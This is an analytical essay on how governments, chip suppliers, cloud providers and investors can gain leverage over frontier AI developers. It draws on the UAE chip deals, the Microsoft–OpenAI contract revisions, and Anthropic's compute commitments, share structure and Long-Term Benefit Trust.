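The United Arab Emirates has money and energy for data centres but makes no advanced chips, so its AI plans depend on American export licences. The American government has used this dependence to win two sets of concessions.

In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, under a deal the American government helped negotiate. In return, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and follow security rules. In May 2025 President Trump backed a plan for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates agreed to prevent American chips from being diverted, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. The two governments reportedly discussed up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department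 authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000, so the American government could still offer most of the chips as a reward if the Emirates kept its commitments.

Washington could ask the Emirates for a lot because it would have lost little by refusing them Nvidia's chips. Demand for the chips exceeded supply, so Nvidia could sell any that the Emirates did not get to other buyers. The Emirates' main alternative was Huawei, which could not meet demand even in China.

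The main published terms concern China, security and investment. They do not require testing of models trained in Abu Dhabi, and the January rule on sales to China does not require model testing either. The American government has apparently not yet tried to trade chips for AI safety commitments, although the Emirates gave up Chinese suppliers and promised large investments, both of which were probably larger concessions than safety testing would be.

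Buyers also have to trust the United States to keep its commitments. On 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", and threatened companies with "tremendous penalties". He gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials, according to EconoTimes. If the Emirates cannot be sure of the next shipment, they have less reason to keep the promises they made in return for chips.

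### What middle powers could do

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (which makes many of the chemicals and tools that chip factories use) have no leading frontier developer, but American developers cannot get enough chips without them. These middle powers could attach their own conditions to exports. South Korea, for example, could license exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only for chips that go to developers who let outside experts test their models. This would affect Google as well as Nvidia's customers, because Google's TPUs also need HBM.

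A cut in the supply of memory or machines would slow all the leading developers without necessarily changing their ranking, so it would be less unfair to any one company than the refusal in the earlier example. It would not quickly put China ahead, because Huawei is even shorter of memory.

So far these governments have mostly used their position when the United States asked them to. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. The Netherlands and Japan added controls in 2023, after the United States tightened its own. Using the same powers against American developers would be a very different decision, and some of these governments might need new laws to do it.

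The strongest objection is that the United States could retaliate. ASML's EUV light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego, and chip factories everywhere use American equipment and software. American export rules can cover foreign products made with that technology, which is how Washington made TSMC drop Huawei as a customer. Samsung and SK hynix also need an annual American licence to send chipmaking tools to their factories in China, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for defence.

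A Dutch dispute with China shows how quickly retaliation can work. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory within days, and European carmakers warned that they would have to stop production. The Dutch suspended their order after seven weeks.

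The United States could also try to replace foreign suppliers. When Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Korean companies found other suppliers and began making more of the chemicals at home. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, Japanese companies had permanently lost some of that business.

Replacing a whole stage of the AI supply chain would take much longer. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, but at first it had to send the wafers to Taiwan for packaging. Micron is American but makes most of its memory chips in Taiwan and Japan. ASML spent about two decades developing EUV machines.

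Retaliation would also hurt American developers. If Washington stopped a Korean memory factory from getting equipment, Nvidia would soon have fewer chips to sell. Even so, a single middle power has much more to lose than a frontier developer, so a threat to stop all exports is hard to believe. A demand for outside testing is more realistic, because accepting it would harm the United States far less than a trade war with its own suppliers. Each new American factory weakens this leverage, so a government that wants to use it has reason to make its demand within the next few years.

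## Cloud contracts, multiple suppliers and in-house data centres

A cloud company can hurt a developer much faster than a chip maker can, because it owns chips the developer is already using. Its leverage depends on the contract and on how soon the developer could move its work elsewhere. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to rent computing power only from Microsoft. By April 2026 it could buy from anyone and sell its products through any cloud, and Anthropic was renting from at least six companies.

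### Microsoft and OpenAI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI needed more computing power than it could afford, so it offered to license some of its technology to Microsoft to help cover the cost. Microsoft has since invested $13 billion in total (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

Under an unusual clause, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report that the two companies agreed in 2023 on a financial test. OpenAI would have AGI once its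 systems could earn the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The companies then loosened the arrangement three times in 15 months.

| Date | Where OpenAI could get new compute | What Microsoft kept or gained |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only | Licence to technology short of AGI |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply it | Exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API; licence and revenue share to 2030 |
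| October 2025 | Anywhere | $250 billion of new cloud orders; licence to 2032, including models built after AGI |
| April 2026 | Anywhere | Non-exclusive licence to 2032; capped payments to 2030 |

In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it any new business before going to a competitor (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. This let OpenAI go ahead with Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and others that it announced the same day.

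Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted its support for the restructuring that the attorneys general of California and Delaware were also reviewing. In exchange, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The terms that Microsoft (2025) published also changed the AGI clause so that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Until the panel did so, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Azure would remain the exclusive host of the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*.

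The remaining exclusivity broke down over a deal with Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI said it would buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Amazon would also sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. On 27 February Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the terms between them had not changed. Azure would still host the API, and the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were "unchanged".

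Two months later both provisions were gone. Microsoft had worried that selling OpenAI's products through Amazon would violate the Azure contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, but it did not sue. Chief executives Sam Altman and Satya Nadella reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves. Since 27 April OpenAI has been able to sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison and Foley both take that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

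Microsoft probably had a good legal argument, but a fight would have been expensive. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for about $280 billion, or 45 percent, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. Microsoft also had reason to want a new deal, because under the October terms a finding of AGI would have ended the revenue-sharing agreement and Azure's exclusive hosting of the API. Its licence to OpenAI's models already ran to 2032 regardless.

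Other outsiders should avoid clauses that end their rights when the developer reaches some level of capability. Such rights disappear when the holder most needs them, and the developer has a reason to announce that it has reached that level. A right that lasts until a fixed date avoids this problem, though it may still expire too early.

Microsoft used its leverage to get money and technology, but the published terms put no safety conditions on OpenAI's training. The October 2025 deal limited how much compute Microsoft could use if it tried to build AGI with OpenAI's technology, so the only published cap on training applied to the supplier. Microsoft also had weaker rights to models that OpenAI kept for internal use than to released models, whereas an outsider worried about internal deployment would want stronger rights to the internal ones. Microsoft's rights to internal models would end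 in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI, while its rights to released models ran to 2032.

### Anthropic's minimum payments

Anthropic never had a single exclusive supplier as OpenAI did, and it has bound itself to several at once. The prospectus for its November 2026 share sale describes minimum payments to three cloud companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the amended figures:

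- Google: at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033.
- Amazon: at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036.
- Microsoft: at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and mid-2033.

Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Spread evenly over each contract's term, the payments come to about $34 billion a year, or 42 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in November.

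According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach. It can also cancel any Microsoft capacity that has not been delivered. Needing fewer chips than expected does not entitle it to end a contract.

These terms also restrain the suppliers. If Amazon refused to provide the chips because it disliked how Anthropic was testing its models, it would probably commit the kind of breach that releases Anthropic from the contract. Amazon could then lose most of the $110 billion. In the bargaining formula, a long contract with a high minimum raises the supplier's cost (C) and lowers the chance that a court would uphold a cut-off (p). The supplier would be in a much better position if the contract required safety tests, because Anthropic would then be the one in breach.

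Anthropic's own customers have made far fewer commitments, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A fall in demand would therefore reduce the company's income much faster than its bills. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it plans for this by ordering only as much capacity as it could afford if growth were near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

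### What the published totals count

News reports give very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments, partly because they count different things and partly because the company kept signing contracts.

- **$475 billion** is Kahn's figure for purchases from cloud companies. It includes up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, which Anthropic may never have to pay because it can cancel those leases.
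- **$542 billion to $567 billion** comes from Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It combines $417 billion of agreements that begin in 2026 and 2027 with $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's TPU chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031.
- **$750 billion** is the most that Kahn arrives at after adding leases of chips to the cloud purchases.
- **$800 billion** is the figure for all "TPU and GPU contracts" given by Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

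All of these are based on the first version of the prospectus, from October. An amendment of 10 November puts Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of it for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $71 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $452 billion before the end of 2030. The rest runs to 2045. Anthropic leaves the later TPU capacity out of its table of obligations because the price depends on how much capacity its suppliers deliver and how they deliver it.

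The $900.9 billion figure is the best measure of how much Anthropic has committed to, but the $276 billion of minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft is a better guide to what it would have to pay if it wanted to leave its contracts. The $276 billion excludes the leases for Anthropic's own data centres.

### The SpaceXAI leases

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips that SpaceXAI no longer needed for training. Anthropic signed further leases up to October. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month, almost as much as SpaceXAI earned in all of 2025.

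The leases run into 2029, but their non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose some of these chips by the spring. Musk said he had asked for the short term himself. He promised "a reasonable off-ramp" but warned that "we might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. (He has also mentioned a condition about harm to humanity, which the section on investment and compute deals covers.)

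SpaceXAI can therefore lawfully cut off Anthropic's chips after giving notice, which Amazon probably can't do. A rough calculation shows how much that could cost Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in revenue and spent $9.9 billion on compute, or about $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute. At that rate, chips that rent for $3.1 billion a month support $5.3 billion of monthly revenue, so losing them would cost Anthropic about $2.2 billion a month after subtracting the rent it saved. If Anthropic needed six months to replace the chips and started looking when it received notice, it would go without them for three months and lose about $6.7 billion.

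If SpaceXAI could immediately use the chips itself and get value equal to the rent, it would lose nothing, and the formula gives a concession of about $3.3 billion. If the chips sat idle for one month, it would lose $3.1 billion in rent, and the concession would fall to $1.8 billion. After two idle months, the concession would be close to zero. The calculation probably understates Anthropic's loss, because many of its chips do research that will bring in revenue only later. But it shows that SpaceXAI's leverage depends heavily on whether anyone besides Anthropic wants the chips.

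Suppliers with large blocks of Nvidia chips could probably find other buyers at the moment. IDC (2026) concludes from Anthropic's Colossus deal with SpaceXAI that the market still does not have enough Nvidia capacity for the largest developers. Anthropic chose SpaceXAI over specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda because it could offer a bigger block of chips in one place.

### Software for four kinds of chip

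A developer can switch suppliers quickly only if its software runs on the new supplier's chips. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns its work to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD graphics processors. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus presents this as a way to save money and rely less on any one supplier.

Software that lets a developer run its models on several suppliers' chips limits the damage from losing a supplier. If a developer has four equal suppliers and one leaves, it loses a quarter of its chips, but it should lose much less than a quarter of its income because it can move its most important work to the other three and drop whatever matters least. A developer whose main model ran only on the lost supplier's chips might have to stop selling that model.

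However, software can't create spare chips, so if Anthropic's other suppliers are already full, it has to drop some work, though it can choose which. Anthropic also depends heavily on Amazon, despite having several suppliers. In a statement that its investor GIC published in May 2026, Anthropic called Amazon's cloud its "primary cloud provider and training partner" and said the two companies had agreed on up to five gigawatts of new capacity. Colossus 1 uses about 0.3 gigawatts, so replacing the full five gigawatts would take more than 15 data centres of that size.

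### Anthropic Direct

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic. Its prospectus warns that they might prioritise their own AI products when chips are short, and that they can learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. Anthropic is responding with a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which it will run its models in data centres it leases itself. It began signing the contracts around the end of September 2026, and the rent totals $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

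Anthropic will not own these data centres. Its partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and notes from the chip company Broadcom will help pay the rent on the chips. So the programme will replace some of Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies with dependence on landlords, electricity companies, chip suppliers and lenders. But a landlord that does not sell AI has no competing model to favour, and would struggle to re-let a building full of chips that Anthropic chose.

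Anthropic Direct will do little for the company in the next few months, since new sites usually take a year or more to build. It matters more for bargaining over contracts that start in 2028 or later. If Anthropic expects to have its own capacity by then, it can refuse terms it would have to accept today.

### OpenAI's own chips and sites

OpenAI has also tried to reduce its dependence by working with several suppliers. Foley reports that it made a deal in 2025 to use Google's cloud. It has also ordered Amazon's Trainium chips, having already arranged to use chips from Nvidia and AMD. In October 2025 it announced that Broadcom would help it develop and install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips, starting in late 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029.

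Having its own chip would reduce Nvidia's leverage over OpenAI more than any other supplier's, but OpenAI would still depend on TSMC and the three memory makers. OpenAI's sites also depend on other companies. At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data centre, Oracle operates the chips and OpenAI rents the capacity. If Oracle withdrew, OpenAI would have no automatic right to keep using the building.

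### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

An outside cloud company could do little harm to Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, because they run most of their AI work in their own data centres. Meta and SpaceXAI still buy most of their chips from Nvidia, which could slow their growth but could not switch off the chips they already have.

Vertical integration moves much of the leverage over compute inside the company. Google's executives decide how many chips Google DeepMind gets and how many go to advertising, search or cloud customers. Someone who wants DeepMind to accept a safety commitment would have to persuade those executives, or the governments and shareholders who can pressure them.

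Integrated developers also gain leverage over those that rent computing capacity. Google could decline to sell Anthropic more TPUs when the current contracts end, and SpaceXAI can take back Colossus 1 next year. But renting out chips can weaken a developer's position. When SpaceXAI leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick argued that no company trying to stay at the frontier gives up capacity, as reported in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceXAI had already moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2, so it may have lost less than Mollick thought.

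### How long it would take to replace each supplier

The contracts show roughly how fast a developer can find new compute. Anthropic got chips from SpaceXAI within about two months of signing in May 2026, because the data centre was already running and its owner had finished with it. Its Microsoft contract dates from November 2025, and the payment period started a year later, in November 2026. The TPUs it has ordered for 2028 will take more than a year to arrive. The table uses these cases to make rough estimates of replacement times, assuming that the other suppliers are willing to sell.

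| Arrangement | Estimated replacement time | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with Microsoft, before 2025 | 1 to 2 years | The contract ruled out other suppliers |
| OpenAI with Microsoft, late 2026 | 9 to 18 months | Very large orders, but several other suppliers |
| Anthropic with Amazon or Google | 1 to 2 years | Few companies could supply gigawatts of capacity |
| Anthropic with Microsoft | 2 to 6 months | Smaller contract, only just begun |
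| Anthropic with SpaceXAI | 6 to 12 months, including 90 days' notice | Large block of Nvidia chips |
| Anthropic Direct, once running | 1 to 2 years | Needs another site with power |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | Weeks to months for rented capacity | Most of their compute is their own |

Delays could lengthen these times. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was late. If several developers lost their suppliers at once, they would also compete for the same few spare data centres.

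Getting compute quickly also costs more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its long contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This spending was a main reason the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic could afford the loss, but a developer with less cash might have to wait for capacity.

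### Dependence on suppliers as a group

One reading of the events of 2026 is that developers have largely escaped dependence on any single supplier. OpenAI used a deal with Amazon to get out of its exclusive terms with Microsoft, and Anthropic rented a data centre from a competitor whose owner had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier that year. On this reading, neither would now have to give in to one cloud company's demand for lack of an alternative.

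On the other reading, developers that used to depend on one supplier now depend on all of them. A few hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and Anthropic has promised three of them $276 billion. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all demanded the same safety test before selling Anthropic more capacity, Anthropic would have few other suppliers of that size to turn to. The three companies would take a legal risk by agreeing on this among themselves, which the section on acting together covers. A government could impose the same condition on all of them by law.

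Suppliers also depend on developers. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it earned from Xbox (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Around 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue was tied to OpenAI (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19 percent of the order backlog at Amazon's cloud division. Microsoft and Amazon could survive the loss of one developer, but a small cloud company that had borrowed to build for a single tenant might not.

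I think the first reading is right about threats to cut off existing chips, and the second is right about new capacity. A cloud company in the middle of a long contract has little leverage, because a cut-off would probably be unlawful and would lose the company a very large customer. But refusing to sell more capacity would break no promise, and frontier developers frequently return for more. Anthropic, for example, signed its current Google contract in March 2026 and was still amending it in October.

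The minimum payments could restore some of the suppliers' leverage if the AI market weakened. A developer that could not pay would be in breach, and its suppliers could then lawfully cut it off or demand new terms. But their leverage would be limited, because a slump that bankrupted Anthropic would probably also leave them with thousands of chips that nobody wanted to rent.

These payments also make some safety demands, such as a pause in training, more expensive for developers to meet. At the rate set out in the November amendment, Anthropic will owe about $17 billion for any 90-day period in the coming year, even if it stops training new models. It could use some of the idle chips to serve customers, but probably not all of them. A supplier that wants a developer to be able to pause could offer to suspend the minimum payments during the pause. This would cost the supplier money, but it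 would remove one of the developer's strongest reasons to refuse.

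## Investors' influence as capital needs grow

Frontier developers need more outside money than ever, but their investors have gained little control in return. Anthropic raised about $117 billion in November 2026, in the largest stock-market listing on record, and its new shareholders together cannot outvote its seven founders. Investors have leverage when a developer needs money soon and can't easily get it elsewhere. OpenAI was in that position in 2025. Anthropic isn't now, but it has promised to pay its suppliers so much that it could be in that position before 2030.

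### Why a growing need for money could work either way

A developer that raises money every year has to keep satisfying investors, and as the sums grow, fewer investors can supply them. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that closed in March 2026, and $110 billion of it came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. If one of them had pulled out, few others could have replaced it. A developer that borrows also has to keep its promises to lenders. One that lists its shares has to publish its accounts, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them.

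But investors also compete to fund frontier developers. In October 2024 OpenAI reportedly asked the investors in a $6.6 billion round not to fund rivals such as Anthropic and xAI. Only a company with plenty of willing investors could make that request, and such a company can also sell non-voting shares. Once its revenue covers its costs, it may not need new investors.

Investors with influence may not use it to make a developer safer. Most want a good return, and some may push a developer to move faster. What investors have asked for therefore matters, as well as whether they got it.

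### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the company's investors had almost no formal power. They could not appoint or remove the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the business, and OpenAI had advised them in its legal documents to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board and heard about the dismissal only just before the public did.

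Microsoft's influence came from being able to hire OpenAI's staff. On 20 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would run a new research group at Microsoft with Greg Brockman, who had resigned as OpenAI's president in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there would be jobs for everyone.

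Other investors added to the pressure. Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt, so the staff stood to lose a lot of money if he did not return. Some investors also looked into suing the board.

The bargaining formula helps explain why the board gave in so quickly. It stood to lose nearly all of OpenAI's staff within days and had no way to replace them. Microsoft's offer to hire them was credible because, although its investment would have lost some of its value, it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and would have gained the people who built it.

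Microsoft's ability to withhold money probably mattered less than the risk that OpenAI's staff would leave. Semafor reported at the time that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of it as cloud credit, so it might have been able to hold back the rest. But a company takes months to run out of money, and OpenAI's board nearly lost its staff over a weekend.

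The staff and investors won Altman's return and a new board. They did not ask for any safety commitment, and they defeated a board whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors. Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up the following July. An independent review found that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about OpenAI's products, so his return doesn't show that staff and investors overruled a decision about safety.

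### What OpenAI's later investors asked for

Investors used money more directly to change OpenAI's structure. Investors in the October 2024 round could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years, and SoftBank's 2025 deadline added pressure. They used this leverage to get the cap on their returns removed. The safety terms came from the two attorneys general, who had no money in the company.

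Investors may also have made OpenAI's spending plans more cautious. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, while raising money, the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, CNBC reported. The second figure covers a shorter period, so the cut was smaller than the difference between the two.

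OpenAI's 2026 round shows how a developer can play large backers off against each other. Amazon's investment, part of it conditional, came with the cloud deal that ended Microsoft's exclusivity. OpenAI needed far more money than in 2019, when Microsoft was its only large corporate backer, but it had more companies to raise it from.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of ordinary shares, which largely separate the right to share in the company's profits from the right to control it.

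| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
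| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own about a tenth of the company, but the single Class F share gives them a majority of the votes. Issuing new shares can't dilute that majority, so the founders would keep it however much more money Anthropic raised. They would also keep it if they gave away almost all their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent.

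Unless most of the founders agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the founders remain in the company that holds it. Outside shareholders could therefore gain influence if the founders fell out or left, but the trust would still choose most of the directors.

Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders, but their shares have no ordinary votes. Their agreements limit Amazon to 12 percent of the company and Google to 14.99 percent. Zinner reports that each investor can waive its own limit, so the limits don't protect Anthropic much. They may be there for the investors' benefit, for example to avoid accounting or competition rules that apply to larger stakes. The lack of votes constrains the two companies much more. If they sold their shares to an unrelated buyer, the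 buyer would get votes, but Class A as a whole would still have only 49.9 percent of the votes.

Outside investors had slightly more formal power before the listing. In October, preferred shareholders chose one of the board's seven directors, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders' share now decides the election of every director the trust does not choose.

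Existing shareholders had a chance to bargain over this change because the founders needed their consent. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked them to approve the new structure. It was meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The shareholders evidently agreed, since Anthropic went public with the new structure in place. They may have valued a quick and successful listing more than their votes.

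### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Four of the five seats are filled. The current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

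The trust can replace directors, but it does not run the company or approve individual models. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to do something reckless, they would have to remove directors and find others willing to stop it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds give that view some support.

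When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now also allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff and the chief executive defeated the board by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's rules give a similar alliance a lawful way to overrule the trust.

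The trust is therefore better protected against investors than against the people who work at Anthropic. An outsider who wants to change one of the company's safety decisions would probably do better to persuade the trustees, the founders or the staff than to buy shares.

### What the November listing showed

Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits.

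Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong, even though a group of scientists had called it "not a safe AI company" the day before trading began. Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share but charged $83, and the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The price fell to $88.91 by the end of the second day, but this didn't reduce the money Anthropic had raised, because investors were by then trading with each other.

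Investors have become used to terms that keep founders in control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies that listed this way have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That record gives investors little reason to refuse such terms, though it doesn't prove that founder control improves returns, since the most promising companies are also the ones that can insist on it.

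Some investors also have little leverage. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for individuals. Thousands of small buyers can't easily agree on a demand, and index funds have to buy whatever is in their index.

Shareholders in the developers' parent companies have a similar problem. Mark Zuckerberg controls about three fifths of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders control just over half at its parent, Alphabet. In October 2026 Meta was seeking to raise up to $95 billion for AI by selling shares, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Even if every buyer of those shares wanted Meta to slow down, Zuckerberg could outvote them.

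### What shareholders can do without control

A stock market listing gives outsiders more information. Rijo reports that on 2 November Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. Meeting the definition could trigger extra safety rules. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models. Officials and competitors could read these disclosures at the same time as investors. Without the listing, Anthropic might not have told the public so soon.

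Shareholders can sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them. This gives Anthropic's lawyers a reason to disclose known dangers, though they may do so in language too vague to be useful.

The listing also made it much easier to sue over Anthropic's public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders can ask a court to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the company's stated public benefit. In a private company, the plaintiffs must own at least 2 percent of the shares, which would be worth $26 billion at Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.3 trillion. In a listed company, they need only $2 million worth, which a medium-sized charity could afford. The charity would probably struggle to win, because courts defer to directors who were well informed and had no conflict of interest, but even an unsuccessful case could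 reveal internal documents.

Shareholders can also sell their shares. If this lowers the price, it hurts employees who are paid partly in shares and could make it harder for Anthropic to recruit. But investors usually sell because they expect lower profits, so a developer that paused training for safety reasons might see its share price fall. This pressure could easily discourage developers from being cautious.

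### How long Anthropic's money would last

Investors' strongest threat is to refuse Anthropic more money, and the sooner the company needs it, the stronger that threat is. Anthropic had $131.9 billion at the end of September, including $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026).

The listing nearly doubled Anthropic's funds, to roughly $249 billion. The company received $91.6 billion from the public sale and $26.0 billion from a private sale of non-voting shares to seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). (Early reports put the public sale at about $81 billion because the banks had not yet bought the extra shares they were entitled to.) *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

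The table shows how long that sum would last if Anthropic had no revenue and paid only for compute and its contractual obligations, most of which are for compute.

| Quarterly cost | Basis | How long $249bn would last |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6bn | Compute costs, second quarter of 2026 | 44 quarters |
| $9.9bn | Compute costs, third quarter of 2026 | 25 quarters |
| $17.8bn | Obligations due in the year to September 2027 | 14 quarters |
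| $29.3bn | Obligations due from October 2027 to the end of 2030 | 8½ quarters |

Anthropic's obligations are a better guide than the first row to how long it could do without investors. That row suggests 11 years, but Anthropic's compute costs rose by more than 75% in the three months after the period it covers. After paying the $71 billion due in the first year, Anthropic would have $178 billion left, enough for about six more quarters at the higher rate, so the money would run out in early 2029.

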